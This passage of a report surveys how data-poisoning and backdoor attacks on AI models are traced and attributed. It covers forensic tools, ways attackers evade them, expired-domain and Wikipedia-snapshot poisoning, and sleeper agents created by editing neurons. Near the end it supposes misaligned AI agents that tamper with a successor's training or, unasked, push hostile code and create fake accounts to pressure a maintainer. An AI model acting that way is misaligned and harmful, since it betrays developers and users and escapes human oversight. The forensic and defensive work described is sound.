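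The team tried six kinds of attack on five datasets: two photo collections, two sets of faces, and a set of 600,000 records used to recognise malicious software. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every combination, including those with an attack triggered by an ordinary pair of glasses, against which the team knew of no effective defence. The slowest trace took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, 2026) still uses clustering for this purpose, applying it to the features of poisoned images.

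These precision and recall rates are excellent for cleaning a dataset, but an accusation needs more care. In the yellow-square experiment, 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned. At the rates Shan and colleagues measured, the procedure would flag about 4,945 of the poisoned pictures and 25 clean ones, whose suppliers could be wrongly accused.

The same procedure can help show whether poisoning happened at all. A classifier can also go wrong because someone doctored the input image or because the classifier is inaccurate. Making it forget any large group of training data tends to disturb these kinds of mistakes, so if the investigator can't rule out either group in the first round, poisoning is probably not the cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on ordinary mistakes and on 100 doctored inputs for each pairing of four attacks and five datasets, and the tool never wrongly diagnosed poisoning.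 However, the procedure can't show whether bad data was planted deliberately, because tanks that a contractor mislabelled by accident would produce the same result.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to blur the boundary between the groups. In one test, adding 10,000 extra images positioned between the poisoned and innocent data cut precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%. A more serious limitation is that attackers supplied 10% of the training data in the standard backdoor experiments on images, a far larger share than 250 documents in a web-scale corpus.

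### Looking for examples with an unusual pull

Hammoudeh and Lowd also scored individual examples, but they worked out why influence functions so often miss poison. They trained networks on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks called every new zero an aeroplane. Without the 150 zeros, they did so only about half the time, so the zeros were responsible. Yet influence functions ranked pictures of frogs as the most influential, and none of the four standard methods Hammoudeh and Lowd tried consistently put zeros in the top five.

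The networks had learned the zeros too well, because a strange and simple pattern is easy to learn. The loss on those examples soon fell almost to nothing, and so did their gradients. The influence formula multiplies by the gradient, ∇ℓ(z_i), so an example that the model has learned well scores close to zero however much it affected the model. Poison usually consists of strange and simple patterns too, so it can score close to zero for the same reason.

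The remedy, which they call renormalisation, is to divide each gradient by its own length so that only its direction counts. Leaving out a constant, their best-performing score is

score(z_i, z) = Σ_t η_t · cos( ∇ℓ_t(z_i), ∇ℓ_t(z) )

where t runs over checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. η_t is the size of the training steps at that checkpoint, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. A high score means that, through much of its training, the model moved towards the odd answer whenever it learned from that example.

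For a normal input, the scores of all the training examples form roughly a bell curve. For an input that an attacker has targeted, the poisoned examples form a separate clump at the high end. An investigator who doesn't know which input the attacker chose can therefore check a list of possible targets for the one with the clump. The investigator then deletes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model, and repeats this until the wrong answer goes away. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that knowing the target also helps analysts reason about who the attacker is.

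| Attack | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech: a burst of noise makes the model mishear a digit | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Photographs: a small added pattern changes the label | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Film reviews: the model misjudges a chosen phrase | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Photographs: correct labels, invisible changes, one target | 65.1% | 0.02% |

In the film-review test, attackers hid 50 poisoned examples among more than 67,000 clean ones, so 0.02% of the clean data is about 13 examples. In the last row, the clean-up missed a third of the poison. The developer might not care, because the attack no longer worked, but the missed third might include the one file whose author carelessly left a clue to their identity. When Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted this attack to evade their own method, the clean-up for one pair of image classes ended after deleting only 17.5% of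 the poison, because the model had already stopped giving the wrong answer. An investigator should therefore keep searching for poison after the model is fixed.

The method can fail if the attacker uses very few examples, if poison makes up so much of the data that it no longer stands out, or if each poisoned example influences the model no more than a clean one does. Hammoudeh and Lowd give 10% as an example of too much poison, the same share that Shan and colleagues used in their backdoor tests. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to build poison with less influence, the method's score for finding the poisoned examples fell only modestly, from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

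### Naming the contributor

Sometimes the investigator mainly needs to know who supplied the bad data. For example, ten hospitals that may not show one another their patients' records can use cryptography to train a model together while keeping each hospital's data secret. This secrecy protects patients, but it also protects any participant who supplies poisoned data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this setting that ranks the participants from most to least suspect without revealing their files.

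UTrace uses the same cosine score, but averages it over each participant's highest-scoring examples, typically the top 32. An average over everything a hospital contributed would hide the poisoning if only one record in a thousand were poisoned. The software calculates the gradients during training, compresses them and stores them with the checkpoints, so an investigation can go ahead even if nobody notices the poisoning for two years and the participants have since deleted their data or left the project.

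Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on images, text and malicious software. Most tests had ten participants, one to four of them malicious. The table shows the share of malicious participants that UTrace caught on one set of photographs. The threshold for an accusation was set to allow about one false alarm in a thousand. The forgetting method, included for comparison, makes the model forget one participant's data at a time.

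| Attack | UTrace, one culprit | UTrace, four culprits | Forgetting, one culprit | Forgetting, four culprits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Correct labels, one target image | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Correct labels, hidden trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

An investigator will almost certainly catch the culprit behind a crude attack, but both methods are nearly useless at this threshold against a clean-label attack shared by four participants. A capable intelligence service would presumably choose the harder-to-trace attack in the bottom half of the table. UTrace's rankings degraded less than its accusations, so an investigator could still use them to decide whom to look at first.

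The forgetting method has a basic weakness when culprits cooperate. If two participants hold the same poison, the model still gives the wrong answer after forgetting either one's data, because the other's copy still affects it. Each participant therefore looks innocent when tested alone. The cosine score avoids this problem because the number of copies doesn't change an example's score.

Rose and colleagues also designed attacks to mislead the forgetting method. One of them scrambled the labels on some of the poison and tied the backdoor to the model's ordinary accuracy. They tested it with one culprit among ten participants, using a ranking measure where 1 means that the culprit always comes first and random ordering would score about 0.29. The forgetting method scored 0.32, while UTrace scored 1. The forgetting method they tested is related to Shan and colleagues' tool but is not the same.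 Both use a quick approximation of forgetting instead of actually retraining the model, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) study a related setting, federated learning, in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. Each participant trains the model on its own machine and sends back only changes to it. They argue that existing defences often work poorly when participants' data differ a lot or when many participants are malicious. Their tool, FLForensics, tries to identify the malicious participants after an attack.

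### When the system looked the document up

Retrieval systems are easier to investigate because they give the language model only the few most relevant texts with each question. If a planted text caused a wrong answer, it was very probably one of those few.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built on this fact, called RAGForensics. The investigator needs the user's question, the wrong answer and the database, but not the inner workings of the search tool or the language model. The software repeats the search and takes the top five texts. For each one, it prompts a language model to judge whether the text is meant to induce the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true, and to explain its judgement briefly. It removes the texts that the model flags and searches again until it has five texts that pass.

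The team attacked systems built on three public sets of questions, mostly by planting five texts for each question, and collected 50 wrong answers for each attack. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of innocent texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. The team also adapted Shan and colleagues' method to retrieval, and that version missed 63% of the planted texts in the worst case. An attacker who knew about RAGForensics could add a sentence claiming that the text encourages the correct answer, or put the correct answer inside the text, but RAGForensics still classified at least 96.4% of texts correctly against these tricks.

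After removing the flagged texts from the database, the investigator can ask the system the original question again. Zhang and colleagues use this to recognise errors that did not come from the database. If the wrong answer comes back, the language model probably learned it in training. This is the ideal test described at the start of the section, in which the investigator deletes data and compares the results. Here it takes one query instead of one training run, because deleting a text from a database does not change the model's parameters.

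RAGForensics cannot trace attacks that aim only to make a system's answers wrong in random ways, because no particular false answer connects the texts to the result. It also cannot distinguish planted texts from honest mistakes, because its language model checks only whether a text leads to the wrong answer. It would label an honest newspaper report that got a casualty figure wrong as "poisoned", along with a planted one. If the database is the open web, a page may also have changed since the chatbot read it, and only the chatbot's operator or a web archive may have the version an investigator needs.

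### What an investigator has to have

| Method | Starting point | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | One wrong answer | The model and the full training set | Training examples |
| Renormalised influence | A list of answers to check | The full training set and checkpoints | Training examples |
| UTrace | One wrong answer | Checkpoints and gradients stored during training | A contributor |
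| RAGForensics | A question and its wrong answer | The database as it was | Documents |

Every method in the table starts with bad behaviour that somebody has already noticed, or at least with a list that includes it. None can search a model for a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. A single misidentified tank is a clearer starting point than a slight bias towards one government, because the bias is spread over thousands of answers, many of which are individually defensible.

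The published tests also involve much smaller systems than a commercial chatbot. The film-review model had 125 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the largest model in the 250-document experiment. Scoring a whole corpus requires calculating a gradient for each document at each checkpoint, which takes about as much computing per checkpoint as one training pass through the corpus. Developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times, so scoring five checkpoints could take as much computing as training the model several times.

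The storage problem is easier to solve. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one document's gradient takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a billion documents would take up 26 exabytes. Compressing each gradient to a thousand numbers, as UTrace does in principle, reduces the total to about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Using only the last layers also saves a good deal of computing. Both shortcuts lose information, and it is not yet clear how much that matters when tracing a backdoor hidden in a very large corpus.

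The number of errors also grows with the corpus. If an investigator wrongly flagged 0.02% of documents, as in the film-review test, a corpus of a billion would yield 200,000 harmless documents alongside perhaps 250 poisoned ones. A sensible investigator would first narrow the search, for example to pages that mention the country in question. That would miss poison that never mentions the subject, such as the lists of numbers that Clarke and colleagues used to make a model answer in German.

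Those lists cause a deeper problem for tracing, because they worked only in combination with clean ones. If an investigator removed the clean lists and retrained the model, the backdoor would vanish, so by the ideal test the clean lists caused it. In a sense they did, but whoever supplied them did nothing wrong. Retraining shows which data made a difference, which is not always the data somebody tampered with.

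The main practical obstacle is access to the training corpus and the checkpoints. Usually only the developer has them, and it may have thrown the checkpoints away. A government that wants to accuse another will need the developer's cooperation, which it may not get if the developer is in the accused country. CrowdStrike showed that DeepSeek's model wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, but only DeepSeek could have traced that behaviour to its data. Outsiders can give a model the opening of a suspect page and see whether it continues word for word. A match may show that the model learned from the text, but not that the text changed its answers on anything else.

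### A document is not an author

Suppose an investigator successfully traces a model's behaviour to 240 web pages. The investigator knows which text caused the behaviour, but each page's address shows only where the crawler found it. People copy text, and developers routinely delete duplicates before training. If an operator's article appeared on 40 sites, the corpus may contain just one copy, from a hobbyist's blog that reposted it in good faith.

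Even when a tracing method names a contributor, as UTrace does, that contributor may be a victim. A hospital that supplied poisoned data may have been hacked, or may have bought the records from a broker. Shan and colleagues therefore describe the result of a trace as a lead to either the source of the poison or a weak point in the supply chain, such as a breached server. To go further, the investigator needs accurate, tamper-proof provenance records, and the team treats keeping such records as an unsolved problem.

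An enemy could also exploit tracing to frame someone else. Shan and colleagues, citing Rid and Buchanan, warn of a false flag in which an attacker designs an input so that the trace ends at an innocent supplier's data. They expect this to be difficult, since the attacker would need access to the training data, and they want a human to confirm any result before someone acts on it. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report wrong answers are honest, but acknowledge that a malicious one could try to incriminate a participant. Investigators should therefore also examine the person who first reported the strange behaviour, especially if that person works for a government with a grudge against the supplier.

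## Finding who placed the data

An investigator who has traced a model's behaviour to 240 web pages still has to find the operator who put them there. Data always reaches a corpus through somebody's computers, and the owners of those computers keep very different records.

| Route | Useful records | Who holds them | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Domain registration, payment, saved copies of the page | Registrar, hosting company, web archives | Archived copies: indefinitely. Server logs: often only months |
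| Wikipedia | Every edit, with its time and account | The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site | Edits: permanently. Editors' network addresses: about 90 days |
| Code, dataset or model repository | Version history, account details, upload logs | The hosting platform, and anyone who made a copy | History: as long as one copy survives. Logs: varies |
| Labelling work | Worker's account, each answer, payment | The labelling firm and its subcontractors | Depends on the contract |
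| User feedback | User's account, conversation, rating | The developer | Depends on its privacy policy |
| Inside access | Log-ins, file changes, approvals | The developer | Depends on the company |

The records that last are mostly about the data, because records about people tend to disappear. An inquiry could easily start two years after the upload, and by then the investigator may have the exact text and the minute it appeared but not the name of the person who uploaded it.

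### Web pages and expired domains

A customer rents a domain name for a short term from a company called a registrar, and gives the registrar a name and an email address. The public part of the registration now usually leaves out the customer's name, which may be false anyway. Payment details are harder to fake, but an investigator normally needs a court order to get them, and a registrar in an unfriendly country may ignore the order.

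Domain registration dates are generally public, and so are the logs of the security certificates that let browsers trust a site. Web archives also keep dated copies of pages. If 30 of the 40 sites that carried the poisoned text registered their domains in the same week through the same registrar, one operator probably runs those 30, even if every registrant's name is false. The investigator can then search the whole group for a mistake that reveals who the operator is.

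Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image collections that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions. Publishing the pictures would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems, so each developer downloads them from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one decides what picture the next developer receives. In 2023, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

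The team also looked for signs that somebody had already done this by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one collection of 3.3 million images, it found one match among the larger domains, and the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. Comparing the files exactly produced two more matches, but both were false alarms because the owners had let their registrations lapse and had re-saved their pictures in a different format. The team found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but it could make only a rough comparison because nobody had kept the original files. About three-quarters of that collection's 5.6 million domains served at least one changed picture, so a changed picture on its own is almost no evidence of poisoning.

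To find out how often people still downloaded these collections, the team bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. Most downloaders worked through the list in order, so the team could tell their downloads apart. A real attacker's server could keep the same log. An investigator who obtained it, perhaps from the hosting company, could learn which developers downloaded the poisoned pictures and when. That would tie the server's operator directly to the model.

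### Wikipedia's edit history

Because developers train models on saved copies of Wikipedia, a false edit can remain in training data after editors remove it from the live site. In 2022 Wikimedia copied the English edition twice a month on a published schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to appear just before a copy was made. Setting aside obstacles such as blocked accounts, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles this way. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They made no edits to test these estimates.

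Researchers have used the public edit history to work out when the software copied each article, usually to within about half an hour. An investigator can do the same, then list the false edits that were live when each article was copied. Most will be ordinary vandalism. But suppose one account made three of them, each in the hour before the software copied that article. With two copies a month, a randomly timed edit has about a 1 in 360 chance of falling in such an hour, so the chance that three such edits all would is about 1 in 47 million.

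Timing an edit to fit the copying schedule would be unusually good evidence that the operator was targeting the people who use the copies, although they include researchers and search companies as well as AI developers. An ordinary vandal wants readers to see the edit and has no reason to care when the copies are made.

Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. They calculated that a one-day delay would let volunteers catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

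### Repositories, labellers and staff

Programmers keep code, and often datasets and models too, in repositories that store every earlier version. An operator can't erase that history by deleting the original, because other people have copies. But the history is less reliable evidence of who made a change. In Git, the standard version-control software, the contributor's own computer supplies the name and date, and both can be false. The hosting platform's log of the upload is better evidence, but normally only the platform has it.

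Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. This would harm the victim more than a change in the model's behavior alone, but it would also help the investigator. As in an ordinary intrusion, there may be malware to compare with earlier cases. There may also be a server to trace, because hostile code often has to contact one.

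A labelling firm can usually tell which worker gave which answer. Suppose a worker mislabels 5% of vehicles at random, but labels all ten tanks marked with a yellow triangle as trucks. The chance of doing that through carelessness is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. It could still be an honest misunderstanding if, for example, the worker thought the triangle marked a supply vehicle. Before accusing anyone, the investigator should read the firm's instructions to its workers and check whether the worker lets other people use the account.

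Inside the developer's own systems, a good log lists every change to a dataset and the account that made it, but the account's owner may know nothing about the change. In the attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine for 2028, Chinese officers steal the passwords of several engineers, so the company's logs would at first make its own staff look responsible.

### Does more control leave more evidence?

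Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning public training data a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't be sure that the poisoned text will get past the developer's filters, end up in the corpus or have the intended effect. Data for the later rounds of training is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them.

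If this is right, an attacker must choose between control and safety. Publishing text leaves little evidence but may achieve nothing. Precise poisoning leaves the same evidence as an ordinary break-in or a recruited employee, such as phishing emails, odd log-ins or unexplained money. Banerjee and Aarne argue only the point about control. The point about evidence is an inference from how intrusions usually go, and it has several exceptions.

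An outsider can place data in a training corpus without breaking into anything by buying an expired domain that supplies some of its pictures. The buyer knows exactly which pictures the domain supplies and which captions go with them. That gives the buyer good control over what enters the corpus, though not over what the model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne note that outsiders could also use feedback, by coaxing bad answers from a chatbot and then rating them highly, which might gradually shift the model.

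The biggest exception is retrieval. An operator who plants a page for a chatbot to look up can ask the chatbot a question, see whether it gives the false answer, and rewrite the page if it doesn't, all without waiting for a training run. But the chatbot's developer may keep a record of those questions. If an account asked about an obscure border village every morning, starting the day before the false pages appeared, investigators would have an excellent lead.

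An attacker can also combine the two approaches. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the officers break into the company to study its filters, then post the poisoned code in public repositories. The public posts look like spray and pray, but the best evidence is in the company's email and log-in records from months earlier. An investigator who finds that public text produced a surprisingly precise backdoor should therefore ask the developer to look for an earlier break-in.

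States have a particular reason to prefer the public route. Banerjee and Aarne think the risk of getting caught deters states, because exposure harms them diplomatically and may lead to retaliation. A government worried about this will choose the route that leaves the fewest records if it can tolerate an uncertain result. Cases that leave good evidence may therefore be a poor guide to how often states poison data.

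### A crowded field of suspects

Hershkovitz lists corporate competitors, criminals, insiders and people with few resources alongside states as plausible culprits. Many of them have already tried some form of poisoning, often openly.

Artists poison data to protect their work. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, slightly alters a picture so that a model trained on enough such pictures learns the wrong idea of, say, a dog. Shan, who led the work on Nightshade, is also the lead author of the tracing tool Poison Forensics. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement of activists who hope to make future models useless by feeding them corrupted material. Some of the deliberate poison an investigator finds in a web-scale corpus is therefore likely to have nothing to do with any government.

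Marketers can promote products by tampering with an AI assistant's memory. Microsoft explains that the assistant treats the planted "facts" as the user's own preferences. A security bulletin from Tech Jack Solutions (2026) counts 31 commercial groups using a related technique, "AI Recommendation Poisoning". If a model keeps praising one country's telecoms equipment, the manufacturer's advertising agency is therefore a suspect as well as the country's government.

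An investigator who has only domain registration records could mistake researchers for attackers. In late 2022, those records would have shown one buyer collecting expired domains from ten training datasets. The buyer was Carlini's team, whose servers returned no pictures and whose home pages explained the study.

Opinions differ on whether criminals are likely suspects. Banerjee and Aarne don't consider them leading suspects, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. They say someone could bias a model that investors use for trading and then bet on the result, but they think this would be too difficult and unpredictable to be worthwhile. Hershkovitz includes criminals among the suspects because poisoning is often easier than a conventional intrusion. The marketers' example suggests that money can be a sufficient motive when the technique is cheap enough.

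Staff with a grudge have the best access. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The accusation concerned the training process more than the data, but the case is a reminder that sabotage inside an AI company can stem from a workplace dispute.

The newest suspects are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Banerjee and Aarne include them because a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, might tamper with its successor's training. They thought the models of the time probably couldn't do this, but later ones might soon be able to.

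An AI agent could also lead investigators to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a British government laboratory is testing an agent that, without being asked, sends hostile code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Investigators could correctly trace the accounts to the British government and still be wrong to conclude that Britain had attacked the project. Investigators who trace an account to an organisation therefore also need to ask whether a person there chose to carry out the attack, and they may need the agent's logs to find out.

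### What happened with XZ Utils

The closest precedent for a patient operator working in public is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) summarises the case. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" made plausible contributions for roughly two years and gained the right to change the project's code. In 2024 this person put the backdoor into two releases, where it affected sshd, the program many servers use for remote log-ins. A Microsoft engineer found it by accident that March while investigating slow log-ins, before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted those releases.

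*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) adds that the attacker hid the malicious code in test files, and that XZ Utils was used by nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux.

The investigators had far better evidence than a poisoning case is likely to provide. They had the hostile code itself, the releases that contained it, the account responsible and two years of that account's public work. Yet *Federated Trust*, from September 2026, gives only the pseudonym, so even a complete public history of what someone did may not reveal who they were.

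Two years of useful work is more than most vandals or marketers would put into a single project, so it suggests someone patient and probably paid, but it doesn't point to a particular country. One person could write 250 poisoned documents in a week, so an attack of that size would narrow the field even less.

### Keeping better records

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. If a dataset's maintainers publish a hash for every picture, a developer can reject any picture that has changed since. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, those responsible for six of the datasets added hashes, and the researchers gave the most popular downloading tool an option to check them. Three newer collections still came out without hashes. Two older collections of faces already had them, but nearly all the tools for downloading those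 collections didn't check them.

Strict checking discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A developer who insisted on exact matches would lose two-thirds of the collection.

Neither a hash nor a digital signature can show that a file was clean to begin with. A signature shows only that someone with a particular secret key approved the file, and in both of the following attacks it led to the victim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software company's build process. The company then signed the corrupted update with its own certificate, and about 18,000 customers installed it. NSFOCUS's *AI Security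 Incident Case* describes a computer worm in 2026 whose users hijacked publishing credentials, so their malicious packages carried valid integrity signatures.

Two additions would make signatures more useful. A public log of every signing, which *Human-Certified Module Repositories* recommends, would let key owners notice signatures they never made. *Federated Trust* proposes requiring several people to sign each release. If two out of three signatures had been required, Jia Tan would have needed a second key or a colleague's approval. The paper would also require each signer to actually review the code, which takes skilled people's time. Nobody can review a billion documents this way, so the rule would suit small, private training sets better than the web.

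**Collection logs.** Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the address and time of collection for every web document, the model that generated any synthetic text, and every later change or filter. The log should go on storage that nobody can overwrite. At 300 bytes per document, a log covering a billion documents takes up 300 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Keeping the documents themselves takes perhaps five terabytes if they average five kilobytes each. Legal risk may be a bigger problem than storage, because a full archive also records all the copyrighted and personal material that the company collected.

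Keeping a log of crawled pages is probably the best value of all the measures for supporting an accusation. It would establish when the poisoned page was online and preserve the page as the crawler saw it. But even a perfect log would identify only a web address, and the investigator would still depend on the registrar or hosting company for the customer's identity.

Saved checkpoints also help investigators work out when a backdoor appeared and whether data caused it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, can turn a capable AI agent into a sleeper agent. This requires no poisoned data, so an investigator could search the whole corpus and find nothing. If the last checkpoint is clean but the released model has a backdoor, the culprit probably had access to the finished file,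 which makes the list of suspects much shorter.

Banerjee and Aarne expected tampering with a model's parameters to be fairly easy to spot, since crude changes cause a sudden jump in the model's errors. An edit to a handful of neurons might not cause such a jump. Microsoft found that leading AI agents can identify the unusual edits. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

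The cost of storage depends on how many checkpoints a developer keeps. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. Fifty copies would need 100 terabytes, which a company that can train such a model can afford. Saving a copy after each of 100,000 training steps would need 200 petabytes, and the full record that Banerjee and Aarne describe, with gradients and batches of data, would be larger still. They acknowledge that this needs a better solution. Training is also not exactly repeatable, so an auditor who reruns it and gets a slightly different model may be unable to rule out tampering.

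**Sharing incidents.** Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI developers, data-centre companies and US security agencies would exchange reports of attacks. The agencies would contribute what they know about particular adversaries' habits. The developers would need legal protection, because existing exemptions from competition law may not cover sharing information about data poisoning. Since September 2026, manufacturers in the European Union have had to report actively exploited software flaws within 24 hours, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. It is unclear whether a poisoned corpus would count as such a flaw.

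Sharing evidence would help most when an operator's traces are spread across several companies. One developer may have caught somebody studying its filters, while another has a model that learned from the same public text and now behaves oddly. Neither could conclude much from its own evidence alone.

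## Linking the culprit to a government, and how sure one can be

Suppose the registrar and the hosting company cooperate, and the 240 false pages turn out to belong to a small marketing firm in a country that benefits from them. The investigator has found the operator, but the country's government may not have been involved, because the firm could have been working for a businessman, a political party or itself.

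### Five kinds of relationship

A state can be connected to an operator in roughly five ways.

| Relationship | What the state does | Evidence for it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own unit | Employs the operators as soldiers, spies or officials | Ranks, state salaries, government offices | An official moonlighting for private money |
| Hired contractor | Pays a company for the work | Contracts, invoices, progress reports | The company also has private clients |
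| Directed group | Gives orders to people outside government | Messages that set specific tasks | Somebody posing as an official |
| Encouraged volunteers | Calls for attacks or praises them, but gives no orders | Speeches, broadcasts, medals | Volunteers who would have acted anyway |
| Tolerated criminals | Knows about them and leaves them alone | Repeated refusals to investigate or extradite | Police who are merely corrupt or overworked |

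Real operators often fit more than one row. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that cybercriminals often live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims. The host government may direct or influence them, and some gangs include state hackers earning extra money, so an investigator who finds a military hacker in a criminal gang can't assume that the military ordered the gang's work.

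Contractors also make it hard to tell which part of a state ordered an attack. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese hacking group that the FBI calls QTFY, whose internet domains the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. Tracing an attack to that company would not show which client had ordered it. The client may also be a minor part of the state. FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* reports that OpenAI linked some accounts to a Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. A provincial office may be carrying out national policy, or an official there may just want to impress Beijing.

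The investigator must first establish the facts needed to apply the legal tests for when a state is responsible for such people.

### Payment, orders and shared staff

The most useful evidence is an order that names the task and was given before the work began. If a ministry official wrote to the marketing firm on Monday asking for articles about a particular border village, and the articles appeared on Thursday, few innocent explanations remain. Payment is weaker evidence, because the ministry may have hired the firm to promote tourism. Shared staff suggest a connection but don't show who was in charge. Shared servers are weaker still, since companies rent them out to anyone and hackers break into them.

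Almost all of the best evidence is secret. Only a few people see an order to poison data, and they usually all work for the state or its operator, so an outsider has to intercept the order or recruit one of them. An intelligence agency that publishes an intercepted message shows the sender which channel is compromised. Agencies therefore tend to announce their conclusions without publishing the evidence.

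Courts sometimes publicly link an operation to a government. In September 2025, somebody left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that "structures of the intelligence service of the Russian Federation" had directed them, according to VSquare, an investigative news outlet. That operation required people to be in Paris, whereas a data poisoner can work from the sponsoring country and never come within reach of a foreign court.

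Leaks are the other main source of public evidence. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group, also ran a large propaganda network. Forbidden Stories' *Sixty Russian agents identified* uses leaked files to show that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) took over the network after his death in August 2023 and financed it through two front companies. More than 60 agents were working for the network in 2024, including at least 17 who had worked for it under Prigozhin.

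The leaked documents behind IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) repeatedly mentioned help from the "SVR", including help with placing agents of influence in the leadership of a UN mission. Sources in European intelligence agencies then confirmed that the service had taken the network "under its wing" at the end of 2023. The leak covered money, staff and plans together, which is unusually good evidence. The reporters still needed the confirmation, because anyone who leaks thousands of documents can slip in a few forgeries.

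### Staff who do not know their employer

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company called Dark Clark. Its operators ran a fake organisation, the Social Research Center, which said it studied the Indian diaspora in the region. Somebody using the name Mia Clark hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the local staff apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

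Dark Clark was aimed at public opinion, mainly at Ukraine's reputation, but a data poisoner could use the same arrangement. An investigator who traced a false page to such a centre would find a real author who sincerely and truthfully denied working for any government. That would not clear the government, so the investigator would need to ask who paid the author and who chose the subjects.

The evidence that Russians ran the campaign came mostly from their use of ChatGPT. They wrote to it largely in Russian and used it to draft reports for their superiors. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the material revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. An operator who reports to a superior is probably not a lone enthusiast, but the superior could work for a company rather than the government.

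OpenAI did not name the organisation responsible, but it found signs of a link to Politology, the successor to Prigozhin's network. The operators had claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to Politology, including a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They had also asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner several times. But according to Lautman, some of their progress reports exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims of credit are weak evidence that they carried out the stunts.

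The claim that the SVR ran Dark Clark combines the findings of two investigations. Leaked documents are good evidence that the SVR controls Politology, but the evidence that Politology ran Dark Clark consists of boasts and curiosity. The combined claim depends on both links, so it is less certain than either one.

### The incidents "traced" to contractors

A well-documented case of poisoning by a state contractor would be a very useful precedent, and Hershkovitz appears to offer several. Hershkovitz writes that recent incidents involving public model repositories and "AI middleware", the software that connects models to other programs, "have been traced to this gray zone of actors", meaning patriotic hackers, state-aligned firms and contractors.

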